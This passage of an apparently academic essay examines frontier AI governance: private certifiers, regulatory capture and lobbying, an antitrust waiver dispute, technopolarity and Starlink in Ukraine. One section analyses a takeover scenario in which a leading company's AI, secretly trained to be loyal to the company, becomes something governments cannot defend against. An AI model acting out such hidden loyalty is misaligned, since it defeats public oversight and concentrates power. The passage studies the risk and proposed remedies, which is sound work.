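This arrangement reverses the Kyoto example, in which states made the rules and private firms checked compliance under public supervision. With AI thresholds, private firms write the rules, and public bodies need the firms' permission to check compliance. Green's categories do not quite fit, because the companies have not delegated authority to the institutes either. Both institutes answer to their governments and choose their own methods.

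The institutes give governments information that they could not get from a developer's own report, and the companies get expert criticism and some credibility in return, so both sides have a reason to continue. But a developer can leave when the arrangement no longer suits it, and it is most likely to want to leave when it expects an unwelcome result or cannot accept a delay. In the EU, a provider no longer has that option because the Commission can now evaluate a model without the provider's agreement. If the Commission uses this power regularly, testing there will look much more like ordinary regulation.

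### Private regulators under public licence

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue for extending private governance in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). They say that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into good technical rules, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. They propose a market for regulation, in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to pursue them. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government can withdraw the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcomes.

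In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes a voluntary system in which the government authorises and oversees several private bodies, and a developer can opt in to one of them. The body would check that the developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over harm that users cause by misusing its models. The protection would not extend to civil-rights or consumer-protection law.

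Ball would certify the company as a whole, including its internal procedures and the models it uses only in-house. He argues against regulating individual models because developers update them almost weekly, and because thresholds based on model characteristics go out of date. Many existing thresholds failed to cover "reasoning" models when they arrived, although these models were plainly at the frontier, because they owe much of their ability to further training after the initial stage. A private body could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by exchanging it directly.

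Ball's underlying argument is that nobody knows which rules will suit a technology that changes this fast, so he would let several sets of rules compete with one another and with existing law. He expects only "a modicum of order" in AI development, not complete control over it.

Both proposals would take authority away from the developers as well as from the state. OpenAI would no longer set the standard, run the tests and make the decision by itself. In Green's terms, the certifiers would hold delegated authority, which requires a public body strong enough to supervise them. The proposals therefore reduce the expertise a government needs, but it must still be able to tell a strict certifier from a lenient one.

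An AI certifier competing for customers would be tempted to please them, as bond-rating agencies are. Those agencies earn most of their fees from the companies and banks whose debt they rate, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave high grades to many mortgage securities that later failed. Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it, while Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing the licence. That threat works well when failures are frequent and visible, but badly for rare disasters, because a lax certifier may look as good as a careful one for years.

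Ball's version also depends on how often courts would otherwise hold developers responsible for their users' crimes. If they rarely would, immunity from such claims is worth little and few developers will pay for certification. If they often would, immunity is valuable to developers, but a person injured by a misused model loses the chance to recover damages from the defendant best able to pay. The bargain is worthwhile only if certification prevents enough harm to make up for this loss, and no one has tried this arrangement with frontier developers.

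### Deference without an alternative

Critics of the co-governance view deny that expertise amounts to authority. In a review of *Who Governs the Globe?*, Pinto (2013) objects that the book's five sources of authority are only sources of influence, and that many of its "governors" appointed themselves. A patient may follow a doctor's advice because the doctor is knowledgeable or because there is no other doctor in town, and obedience for the second reason is little evidence that the doctor has a right to decide.

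Krisch (2017), in *Liquid authority in global governance*, defines deference as giving up one's own judgement without being forced or persuaded to, which presupposes some freedom to act otherwise. A government that accepts a developer's threshold because it has no means of setting another has not deferred in this sense. Hall and Biersteker summarise a similar argument that the management scholar Stephen Kobrin made about high-technology industries a generation ago. Research had become so expensive, he argued, that a state could either surrender some of its authority to private firms or keep its autonomy and fall behind.

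Krisch allows for pressure. An actor may feel it has no choice but to defer to a body because others recognise that body and penalise those who do not. A small developer might doubt the value of safety frameworks but write one anyway because its corporate customers expect it. The body that promotes such frameworks would still have authority, provided that the customers recognised it freely.

The best evidence of real deference therefore comes from governments that had an alternative. The EU had the legal power and the market to set capability thresholds itself, but its code of practice requires signatories to define their own levels of risk and justify them to the AI Office. The EU chose to rely on the companies' judgement, though under supervision and in a way it can revoke. This would be stronger evidence if the EU had had enough expertise to write the thresholds well. The UK's reliance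 on OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models is harder to count as deference. Its institute tests the models because the government does not want to take the companies' word, and it accepts their terms because it has no law to impose its own.

Most governments have neither a testing institute nor a market that developers need. They may repeat a company's safety claims because no one else has supplied any, and their dependence on foreign models makes it harder to object. By Krisch's definition, companies have more authority in Brussels, where officials could overrule them, than in countries whose governments cannot.

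## The case that companies capture the rules

The EU lets developers define their own levels of risk partly because they know their models best. Critics of the companies warn that this dependence can lead to regulatory capture. An official who gets most of her information from a developer may come to share its view of which risks matter and which safeguards cost too much, and the resulting rule may suit the company better than the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, lists conditions that make capture more likely, and AI meets all of them: the technology changes fast, the industry knows much more than its regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

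### From Stigler to a test of capture

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually obtains regulation for itself, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Cash is often less attractive than it looks, because every newcomer can claim a share. American oil refiners, for example, had import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Receiving $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners, but the quotas kept the gain among existing firms.

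Voters tolerate such arrangements because each voter loses only a little, while each producer has a lot at stake. Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that the smaller, more compact group will organise better (ProMarket, 2021).

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways competed with trucks mainly over short distances, so he expected, and found, stricter limits in states where the average rail journey was short. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. Together these factors explained about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

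Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that his followers too readily inferred a rule's purpose from its effects. For example, one economist noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a workplace cotton dust standard once they complied with it, and concluded that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the standard may have survived through inertia or because the public liked it.

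Under a strict definition quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, capture occurs when regulation, in law or in application, repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture must therefore show what the public interest was, that regulation shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately caused the shift.

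Suppose developers ask a legislature to raise the amount of computing power at which a model becomes subject to extra duties, and the legislature does so. The request is lobbying. If the developers convinced officials, with evidence the officials could check, that the old threshold covered harmless models, they used persuasion. If the officials had already planned the change, the two sides agreed. The change is capture only if the new threshold exempts models that the public needed the law to cover, and the developers' efforts caused this. If officials raised the threshold unasked, for fear of losing investment, that would be structural power, which needs no action by the industry.

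The public interest is usually the hardest of these to establish. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that one can look for it in the statutes a legislature has passed. Few statutes cover frontier AI, however, and experts disagree about what new ones should achieve. A rule may also serve the public and still favour large firms. In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of requiring drug makers to prove their products safe and effective, which an established company can afford more easily than a small one. Compulsory safety testing for AI models could well have the same effect, even if no developer intended it.

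### Who takes part in global rule-making

Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods extended Stigler's argument from national governments to international rules in *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009). They argued that capture depends on two conditions. The first is whether outsiders can attend the forum where the rules are made, see drafts and object. The second is whether people outside the industry know that the existing rules harm them and have the means to keep pressing for better ones. Capture is most likely when the forum is closed and there is little outside pressure. Opening the forum helps only if outsiders have the time and money to take part, while public pressure on a closed forum tends to produce cosmetic changes.

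In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, companies promised governments that they would set their own thresholds. The process that produced these commitments was fairly closed. The incidents of summer 2026 increased outside demand for better rules, but Mattli and Woods would expect that demand to improve the rules only where outsiders can also take part in the negotiations.

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied private bodies that write global technical standards, including the International Accounting Standards Board and the International Organization for Standardization. They surveyed American and European companies and concluded that expertise and money were not enough for a company to get the standard it wanted. It also needed early news of a proposal and a national body that could speak for its whole industry. European manufacturers had both, because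 each country had a single recognised standards organisation. American manufacturers had many competing organisations and often heard of a draft too late to change it. In accounting the advantage was reversed, because the United States had one dominant standard-setter.

Technical standards may determine what a law requires in practice, but few outsiders monitor them because they look neutral. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets approved European standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that more than half the members of the committee writing those standards came from companies or consultancies. This is a reason to watch the committee and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but the membership does not show that the standards are bad.

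### Evidence from Washington and Brussels

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. These were the most common answers, apart from influence through the media, which came up in seven interviews.

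| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies publish their own safety policies, which become the starting point for legislation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Companies fund laboratories and supply computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
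| Status | 7 | Executives dismiss outside experts as out of date |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about the industry's influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed the danger that Stigler emphasised, that incumbents would use strict rules to keep competitors out. One of them said that companies were not yet seeking such protection because AI was not yet a commercial success, a reason that no longer applies.

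The counts show which channels experts noticed, but not how well each one worked. Wei and colleagues excluded anyone who then worked for a company that builds general-purpose models. This avoided self-serving answers, but left out the people best able to say what the companies intended.

The study also reports that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. It reports that 77% of the AI meetings that senior members of the European Commission registered that year were with industry. Officials may have needed to hear from the companies they were about to regulate, but civil society had far fewer chances to correct what the companies said.

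OpenAI sent European regulators a white paper arguing that they should interpret the AI Act's high-risk category narrowly for general-purpose systems. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) presents the white paper as an example of capture. By Carpenter and Moss's test it is only lobbying, because it doesn't show that OpenAI got what it wanted. The final Act did not automatically classify general-purpose models as high-risk, as OpenAI had wished, but it gave them separate binding duties. Whether this was a shift away from the public interest depends on how well those duties work.

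Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who helped found the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. This case comes closer to the definition of capture, because the benefit would have gone to an identifiable company and the lobbyist had inside knowledge of the government. The Act now gives some exemptions to open-source models, except the most capable ones. Mistral's lobbying may have contributed to that result, as may the many researchers who favoured open models for their own reasons.

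In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl made a similar complaint about the EU's code of practice. They reported that model developers had separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, while other participants were limited to large online meetings and written comments. Despite this access, Meta refused to sign the finished code.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture on a larger scale. They drew up a list of 27 patterns and found 249 cases of them in 100 news articles published around the negotiations on the AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. Claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape were among the most frequent. People can make such claims sincerely, and officials can reject them, so a count of them measures the industry's efforts better than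 its success. News articles also over-represent conflict, because journalists seldom report routine meetings that change nothing.

Companies have also become more open about their political spending. In their federal disclosures for 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million of lobbying. Meta reported more than $26 million, though that covered all subjects, not only AI. Larger sums went into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on American elections), started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and, as a private donor, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. It campaigns against candidates who favour strict state regulation, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic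 gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The spending is good evidence of action and intent, the last part of the test, but it is little evidence of whether any rule changed.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides the best quantitative evidence against one form of capture. When a US agency plans a rule, it usually has to invite public comments, and some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract the sources cited. For comments of equal length, businesses offered less evidence than others. Universities, government bodies and civil-society groups cited significantly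 more research and law.

This counts against the idea that companies dominate through written comments alone, but it does not show whose comments officials followed. Earlier research on American rule-making, which Tran and colleagues review, found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. A company that can meet officials privately may not need to put its best evidence in a public comment.

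### The antitrust waiver

The September 2026 dispute over antitrust law is a good case for trying the full test because the request, the objections and the official replies are all public. Amodei wanted the leading developers to slow down together. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so he wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, a Reuters report). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a larger request, in which companies asked Congress and regulators for a "broad" exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The difference matters because competitors need much less protection to discuss safety than to agree to delay their products.

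Ferguson, who said he was giving his personal opinion, objected mainly to the combination of requests. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, in Mondaq's account. An exemption alone would give the leading companies little protection, because competitors could catch up while they slowed down. Regulation would have to hold those competitors back too. Even without that protection, the leaders might profit from a joint slowdown, since each could spend less on training without losing customers to the other leaders.

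Carpenter suggests looking for the public interest in statutes, and antitrust statutes protect competition. In August, Ferguson had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to their almost weekly releases (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026)). But that speed alarmed Amodei, who thought that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet within six months. If he was right, a slower race would have served the public better. American courts are reluctant to accept less competition for the sake of safety. In a 1978 case, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

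The second part of the test fails because there was no shift. By mid-November no exemption was known to have followed, and officials of both parties had argued against one. Stanley Woodward, then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was sufficient and offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. He cited a 2014 policy statement in which the agencies said companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law did not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, and Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, also saw no need for special treatment.

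The companies did act, as the third part requires, but they did not act together, and their intent is disputed. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a contract to stress-test each other's commercial models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that developers already had good reasons to move at a safe pace without coordination.

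The officials were probably right about sharing information, but their answer does not cover a joint slowdown. Mondaq points out that an agreement on release dates or the pace of development is much closer to what antitrust law forbids than an exchange of warnings about vulnerabilities. Even with guidance from the agencies, companies could face private lawsuits. One plaintiff has already sued over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow the technology, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A developer that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would have had a reason to ask for an exemption, so the request is weak evidence that it wanted to exclude competitors.

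In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. One warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and gives neither the experts' names nor their number, so the poll mainly shows that scepticism extended beyond the companies' usual critics. The Justice Department and the FTC had begun revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors before Amodei's essay (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026)). If the new version allowed the leading developers to agree on release dates, that change would be worth investigating as possible capture.

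An accusation of capture can also serve a commercial interest. Aidan Gomez, who objected that a few "commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind a waiver, co-founded Cohere, a smaller competitor. A post on the forum LessWrong uses the term "reverse regulatory capture" for alleging capture to prevent regulation. Gomez's interest is a reason to judge his argument by the same standard as Amodei's, though it does not make him wrong.

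### Divided companies and unwelcome laws

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, while technology trade groups opposed it. The endorsement shows that AI companies do not resist every binding rule, but it is consistent with Stigler's view that industries seek regulation. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want to turn its existing practice into law, because compliance then costs it little and competitors have to match it. Anthropic had published a safety framework two years before it supported a law that required one. Its support would be stronger evidence of public spirit if compliance had cost Anthropic more than its rivals.

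Ball doubts that technology companies often behave as Stigler predicts. He writes that in recent decades they have rarely lobbied for new regulatory barriers against competitors, though they have often used existing ones. He worries more that other groups whose income AI may threaten, such as lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, could press a central regulator to protect them. The railways in Stigler's example did something like this when they used state law against trucks. Ball's argument shows that AI companies are not the only groups that could capture a regulator, but the record he cites comes mostly from a time when few people proposed licensing software.

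The election spending is further evidence that the companies are not all pursuing one plan, since Anthropic's money supports the kind of candidate Leading the Future was set up to defeat. When companies make conflicting claims, officials can check one against another. But a single faction can still capture a rule, as Mistral might have done if it had won its exemption. Rivals may also share interests on matters that attract less attention, such as how much they must reveal to outside evaluators.

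The EU adopted binding duties for general-purpose models after companies had lobbied against them, and California enacted SB 53 over the trade groups' objections. The industry therefore does not control these legislatures, though it may have weakened the laws they passed. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which required less of developers. This sequence is consistent with either capture or persuasion. Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, and some independent researchers agreed with him.

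Companies that lose in the legislature may do better with the agency that applies the law, where fewer people are watching. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed expected companies to compete for the officials who write the first AI rules, because an agency's reading of a single line might determine whether a business survives. The European AI Office began using its powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026, so such a pattern has had little time to appear.

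## The case that the largest companies are powers in their own right

Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, argues that the largest technology companies have power of their own, beyond their influence over the rules governments issue. In a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* article, he called this the "technopolar moment" and proposed treating the biggest companies as "similar to states", as Axios reported in *Treating tech giants as nation-states* (2021). Eurasia Group defines technopolarity as an emerging order in which these companies rival nation-states as the main players in international affairs, and in which control over data and algorithms matters more than territory and armies.

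### Sovereignty over digital space

Bremmer thinks companies are sovereign in the digital world because they built it and write its rules. His main example in his summary of the article, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, is the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. On their own initiative, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that rioters had used. Bremmer also credits Microsoft, not the National Security Agency, with discovering a Russian hack of US government agencies in 2020. The security company FireEye raised the alarm first, but it was also a private firm.

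The Capitol episode shows how firmly companies control their own services. It is weaker evidence of power over the state, because taking away Trump's accounts did not remove him from office. Four years later he was president again, and Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Google's Sundar Pichai had prominent places at his inauguration, as Atal, Taggart and colleagues note in *Oligarchic sovereignty* (2025), a collection of essays on technology billionaires.

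*The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) applied the thesis to AI. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that, outside China, a handful of companies decide what models can do, who may use them and where, and that only these companies understand most of what they are building. They also argue that the rules must cover every country and every developer, because models spread easily and a single dangerous one could do harm anywhere. In their view, governments cannot write such rules alone, so companies should attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI. They consider a structure that excludes companies "doomed to fail". Suleyman had a stake in this conclusion, since he then ran the developer Inflection AI. Governments have since included companies to some extent. Company leaders have attended a G7 summit, and nine companies signed the Paris Call of 2026.

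However, a treaty can govern companies that never sign it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 binds only states, but it requires them to pass laws that bind their chemical companies. The chemical industry advised the negotiators, so this precedent supports consulting AI companies but not making them parties to a treaty. Bremmer and Suleyman also want states to keep a final veto, and a body that others can veto is not sovereign in the usual sense. They predicted that a few businesses would largely determine AI's path for at least the next few years, whatever policymakers in Brussels or Washington did. But in June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two of its best models.

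Supporters of the thesis often compare companies with countries by size. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, points out that Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual GDP. This comparison exaggerates the company's size, because market value reflects all the profits investors expect a company to make in future, while GDP measures what a country produces in one year. Newman's better evidence is that private firms have taken over work from national agencies. Anthropic, for instance, said in September that it had disrupted an Iranian plot to use Claude to target US warships.

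By 2025 Bremmer had revised his view. *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, published by GZERO Media, describes a hybrid world in which American technology leaders have growing influence over their government, while Chinese companies serve theirs. He observes that advanced AI cannot grow without state support, and that some of the entrepreneurs who once hoped to escape the state now try to capture it. This is close to the view of critics who allege capture. If companies need a government enough to capture it, they are less independent than his original thesis implied.

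### Companies that governed

Some past companies were powers in their own right. In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman use the term "company-states" for the English and Dutch East India Companies and similar bodies, which traded for profit but also governed, fought and negotiated. European rulers granted them these powers by charter, partly because the rulers themselves could not yet project force across oceans. Other states in Europe and Asia treated the companies as sovereign. The table compares the English company with a frontier developer.

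| Power | English East India Company | Frontier developer in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Royal charter from 1600, with a monopoly on English trade with Asia | Ordinary incorporation, without a monopoly or public powers |
| Army | About 200,000 soldiers in the early 1800s | None, though some models have hacking abilities that would be useful in a conflict |
| Courts | Courts in its settlements that could punish residents | None, though it can close a customer's account |
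| Taxes | The land revenue of Bengal from 1765 | None |
| Territory | Bombay, Madras and Calcutta, later much of India | None; its data centres stand on land that states govern |
| War and treaties | Both, with Asian rulers | Neither, though it can sign voluntary codes and declarations |

A frontier developer has none of these powers in full. But it can withdraw a service from users in dozens of countries at once without sending anyone there, which the East India Company could not do.

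The British state also prevailed over the East India Company in the end. Parliament began to supervise the company in 1773 and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858. But by then the company had ruled Bengal for almost a century, so the state's victory did little for several generations of the company's subjects.

Maha Rafi Atal, who introduces *Oligarchic sovereignty*, argues that some technology billionaires want territory of their own, as colonial companies once had. In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed that a technology company that bought 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion could impose taxes and set up courts and school districts. He backed down after an outcry. The founder of Praxis, a venture that wants to build new self-governing cities, went to Greenland to try to buy it, but it was not for sale. Atal notes that the colonial companies had armies, whereas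 today's billionaires need the state to turn their property into territory. These schemes show ambition more than power, and neither came from a frontier developer.

The political scientist Swati Srivastava rejects the choice between sovereign states and sovereign companies. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) distinguishes sovereignty as an institution from sovereignty as a practice. Only states belong to the institution, so a technology company cannot join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty, even if it is richer than most states. The practice is the work of governing, which states often do with private partners. Under what Srivastava calls *hybrid sovereignty*, a state's sovereign power can have both public and private sources, so a state does not become less sovereign by relying on a contractor's soldiers or a company's servers. The EU,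 for example, regulates American technology companies while working with them on its "sovereign cloud".

Hybrid sovereignty describes the relationship between AI companies and governments better than technopolarity does, but it does not predict which will prevail when the two want different things.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, reached Ukraine within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The Ukrainian army came to depend on it for communications and for flying drones. Two decisions attributed to Musk later that year are easily confused.

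Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea so that its submarine drones could attack Russian warships, and he refused. According to a biography of Musk cited in SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023), he had spoken with senior Russian officials and feared a "mini-Pearl Harbor".

The other concerned Kherson, a region that Ukrainian troops were retaking in September 2022. Three unnamed people told Reuters that Musk had ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage in parts of the region (Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). Liza Brovko's summary of the Reuters investigation adds that engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, disrupting a plan to encircle Russian forces in the town of Beryslav. If the sources are right, this was much more serious than the refusal over Crimea, because the troops were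 already relying on the connection. Alina Utrata's *Oligarchic sovereignty* states as fact that Musk disabled access to thwart a counteroffensive. Her description fits Kherson but not Crimea, where the dispute was over coverage Ukraine did not yet have.

The US government had little formal power over Musk at the time. Atal and colleagues quote a senior Pentagon official who recalled, "It wasn't like we could hold him in breach of contract." The under secretary of defense for policy telephoned him instead. The Pentagon had no contract until June 2023, when it announced that it was buying Starlink services for Ukraine.

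In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian defence ministry drew up a list of approved Starlink terminals and blocked those that Russian troops were using despite US sanctions. *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine* (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026) reports a Ukrainian adviser's claim that Russian command and control had collapsed. According to a Russian military blog, however, backup radios were working. Some Ukrainian units also lost their connection while the government was still registering terminals.

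The next decision went against Ukraine. On 14 October 2026 two prominent Ukrainians, one of them a presidential adviser, reported that SpaceX had restricted Starlink terminals at the front and slowed the drones that relied on them (relayed in Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning*, 2026). Unnamed sources then told Reuters that the order had come from the White House, although one senior official said it had not come from the president. Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) identifies the affected service as Starshield, the military version of Starlink. At the end of the month Khimich expected no early solution (*The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, 2026).

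Starlink therefore supports the technopolar thesis less well in 2026 than it did in 2022. Musk made his early decisions, which affected a war, without any government's authority. But he is not known to have defied an order from Washington, so it remained unclear whether Washington could have compelled him. If Reuters' sources are right about October 2026, the White House gave an order and SpaceX carried it out. Ukraine seems to have understood that the decision was Washington's. President Zelenskyy said that his defence ministry had sought US approval to use Starlink on Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. It made little practical difference to the troops at the front whether a company or a foreign government had cut the connection.

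### How a company might overpower a state

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that the United States could come to depend on one of its own companies as heavily as Ukraine depended on a foreign one. The argument has several steps, each of which rests on an assumption.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| 1. Armies, police and auditors come to need AI to defend against AI | Attacks that use AI outpace human defences |
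| 2. One company is a few months ahead when AI starts to match human AI researchers | The leading companies remain close, but not level |
| 3. Its small lead in time becomes a very large lead in capability | AI speeds up AI research enormously, and rivals cannot copy or steal the results in time |
| 4. No other AI and no human institution can defend against the company's system | Greater capability brings a decisive advantage |
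| 5a. The government relies on that system, which is loyal to the company or its chief executive | The company can train it to be loyal, and officials do not find out |
| 5b. Alternatively, the company keeps the system to itself and develops advanced weapons | It can obtain materials, factories and time without the state stepping in |

Cotra says that much of this depends on "takeoff speed", the rate at which progress accelerates once AI does the research. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI made research twenty times faster, that lead would be worth five years of progress at the present pace. The rival would reach the leader's level three months later, but the leader would have advanced further by then. The calculation fails if research at that speed also needs many more chips, because AI research alone cannot supply them.

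Developing weapons in secret is probably the hardest step, because it requires a physical industry that officials could notice. In a related comment on the essay, a reader named Linch objected that governments are much more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, and to control the release of models and the aims they are trained to pursue. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, issued the same month, makes intervention by Washington more plausible. Nationalisation would stop a company from overpowering the state, but it would also concentrate great power in the executive branch, as Linch acknowledges.

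Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level, but a tighter race would leave each of them less time for safety work. She prefers two other measures. Companies would have to let anyone buy any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. A third party would verify both. The obvious drawback of the first measure is that it would have prevented Anthropic from limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview, which the company did because of the model's hacking abilities.

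### Force, loyalty and territory

Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied to Bremmer in 2021 that "the smart money would be on states". In the passage reproduced in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), he argues that companies owe their privileges, such as limited liability, to governments. States control the legitimate use of force, and citizens in nearly every country are willing to risk their lives for them. In an emergency, people turn to the government, not to the head of Apple. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not get the chips it needed because a government decided to block the sales.

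Bremmer conceded that the servers, data centres, money and people behind cyberspace are all in places that states control. Woods had already observed in *Tech Firms Are Not Sovereigns* that governments were requiring companies to store data locally.

AI could weaken Walt's argument about force. A developer might be able to use its best models to hack computer networks and do more damage than many small states could. But a company that attacked a ministry's network would still be committing a crime, and the police could arrest its executives.

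Loyalty gives states an advantage because they need people to fight and work for them. As AI systems do more of this work, that advantage shrinks, because a company with capable systems would need fewer willing followers. But governments could use such systems too, and better software alone would not convince citizens that a company was entitled to rule them. Walt's point about emergencies is easier to challenge, because although people may still turn to the government after a cyberattack, the government may need the company's help to respond.

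AI has done little to free companies from law and territory, since developers still need data centres and scarce chips. Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* describes export controls and bans on foreign platforms as ways for states to assert control over the AI supply chain in response to private firms' power over it. States also last longer. Daniel Drezner, writing in *Oligarchic sovereignty*, found that none of the ten most valuable companies of 1980 was in the top ten in 2025, whereas eight of the ten largest economies were. That record would be little comfort if a company needed only a few months of superiority, as in Cotra's scenario. By the end of that scenario, the police and the army would be running on the company's AI, so a government could no longer count on them to enforce the law against the company.

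## Whether governments steer the voluntary codes

Governments seldom use their power to stop a model. Far more often they ask for voluntary commitments, and since 2023 they have asked AI companies to accept at least seven sets. The companies accepted public direction without a law if officials decided what the commitments contained, but they set the standard themselves if officials mostly endorsed what the companies were already doing.

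### Governing through others

Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl studied this kind of governing in *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015). International organisations rarely have power over the *targets* whose conduct they want to change, so many act as *orchestrators* by enlisting an *intermediary*, a body with more influence over the targets and roughly the same goals. The orchestrator can offer money, advice, a place to meet or public approval, but the intermediary is free to leave. The UN Environment Programme, for example, has no authority over companies, but it supported the Global Reporting Initiative, a non-profit whose standard many companies use for their sustainability reports.

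Abbott and colleagues distinguish orchestration from three other ways of governing:

| | The governor can compel | The governor needs consent |
|---|---|---|
| It deals with the target directly | Regulation, such as the EU AI Act | Collaboration, such as a pledge that companies make to a minister about their own conduct |
| It works through another body | Delegation, such as the use of private firms to check projects under the Kyoto Protocol | Orchestration, such as the UN programme's support for the reporting standard |

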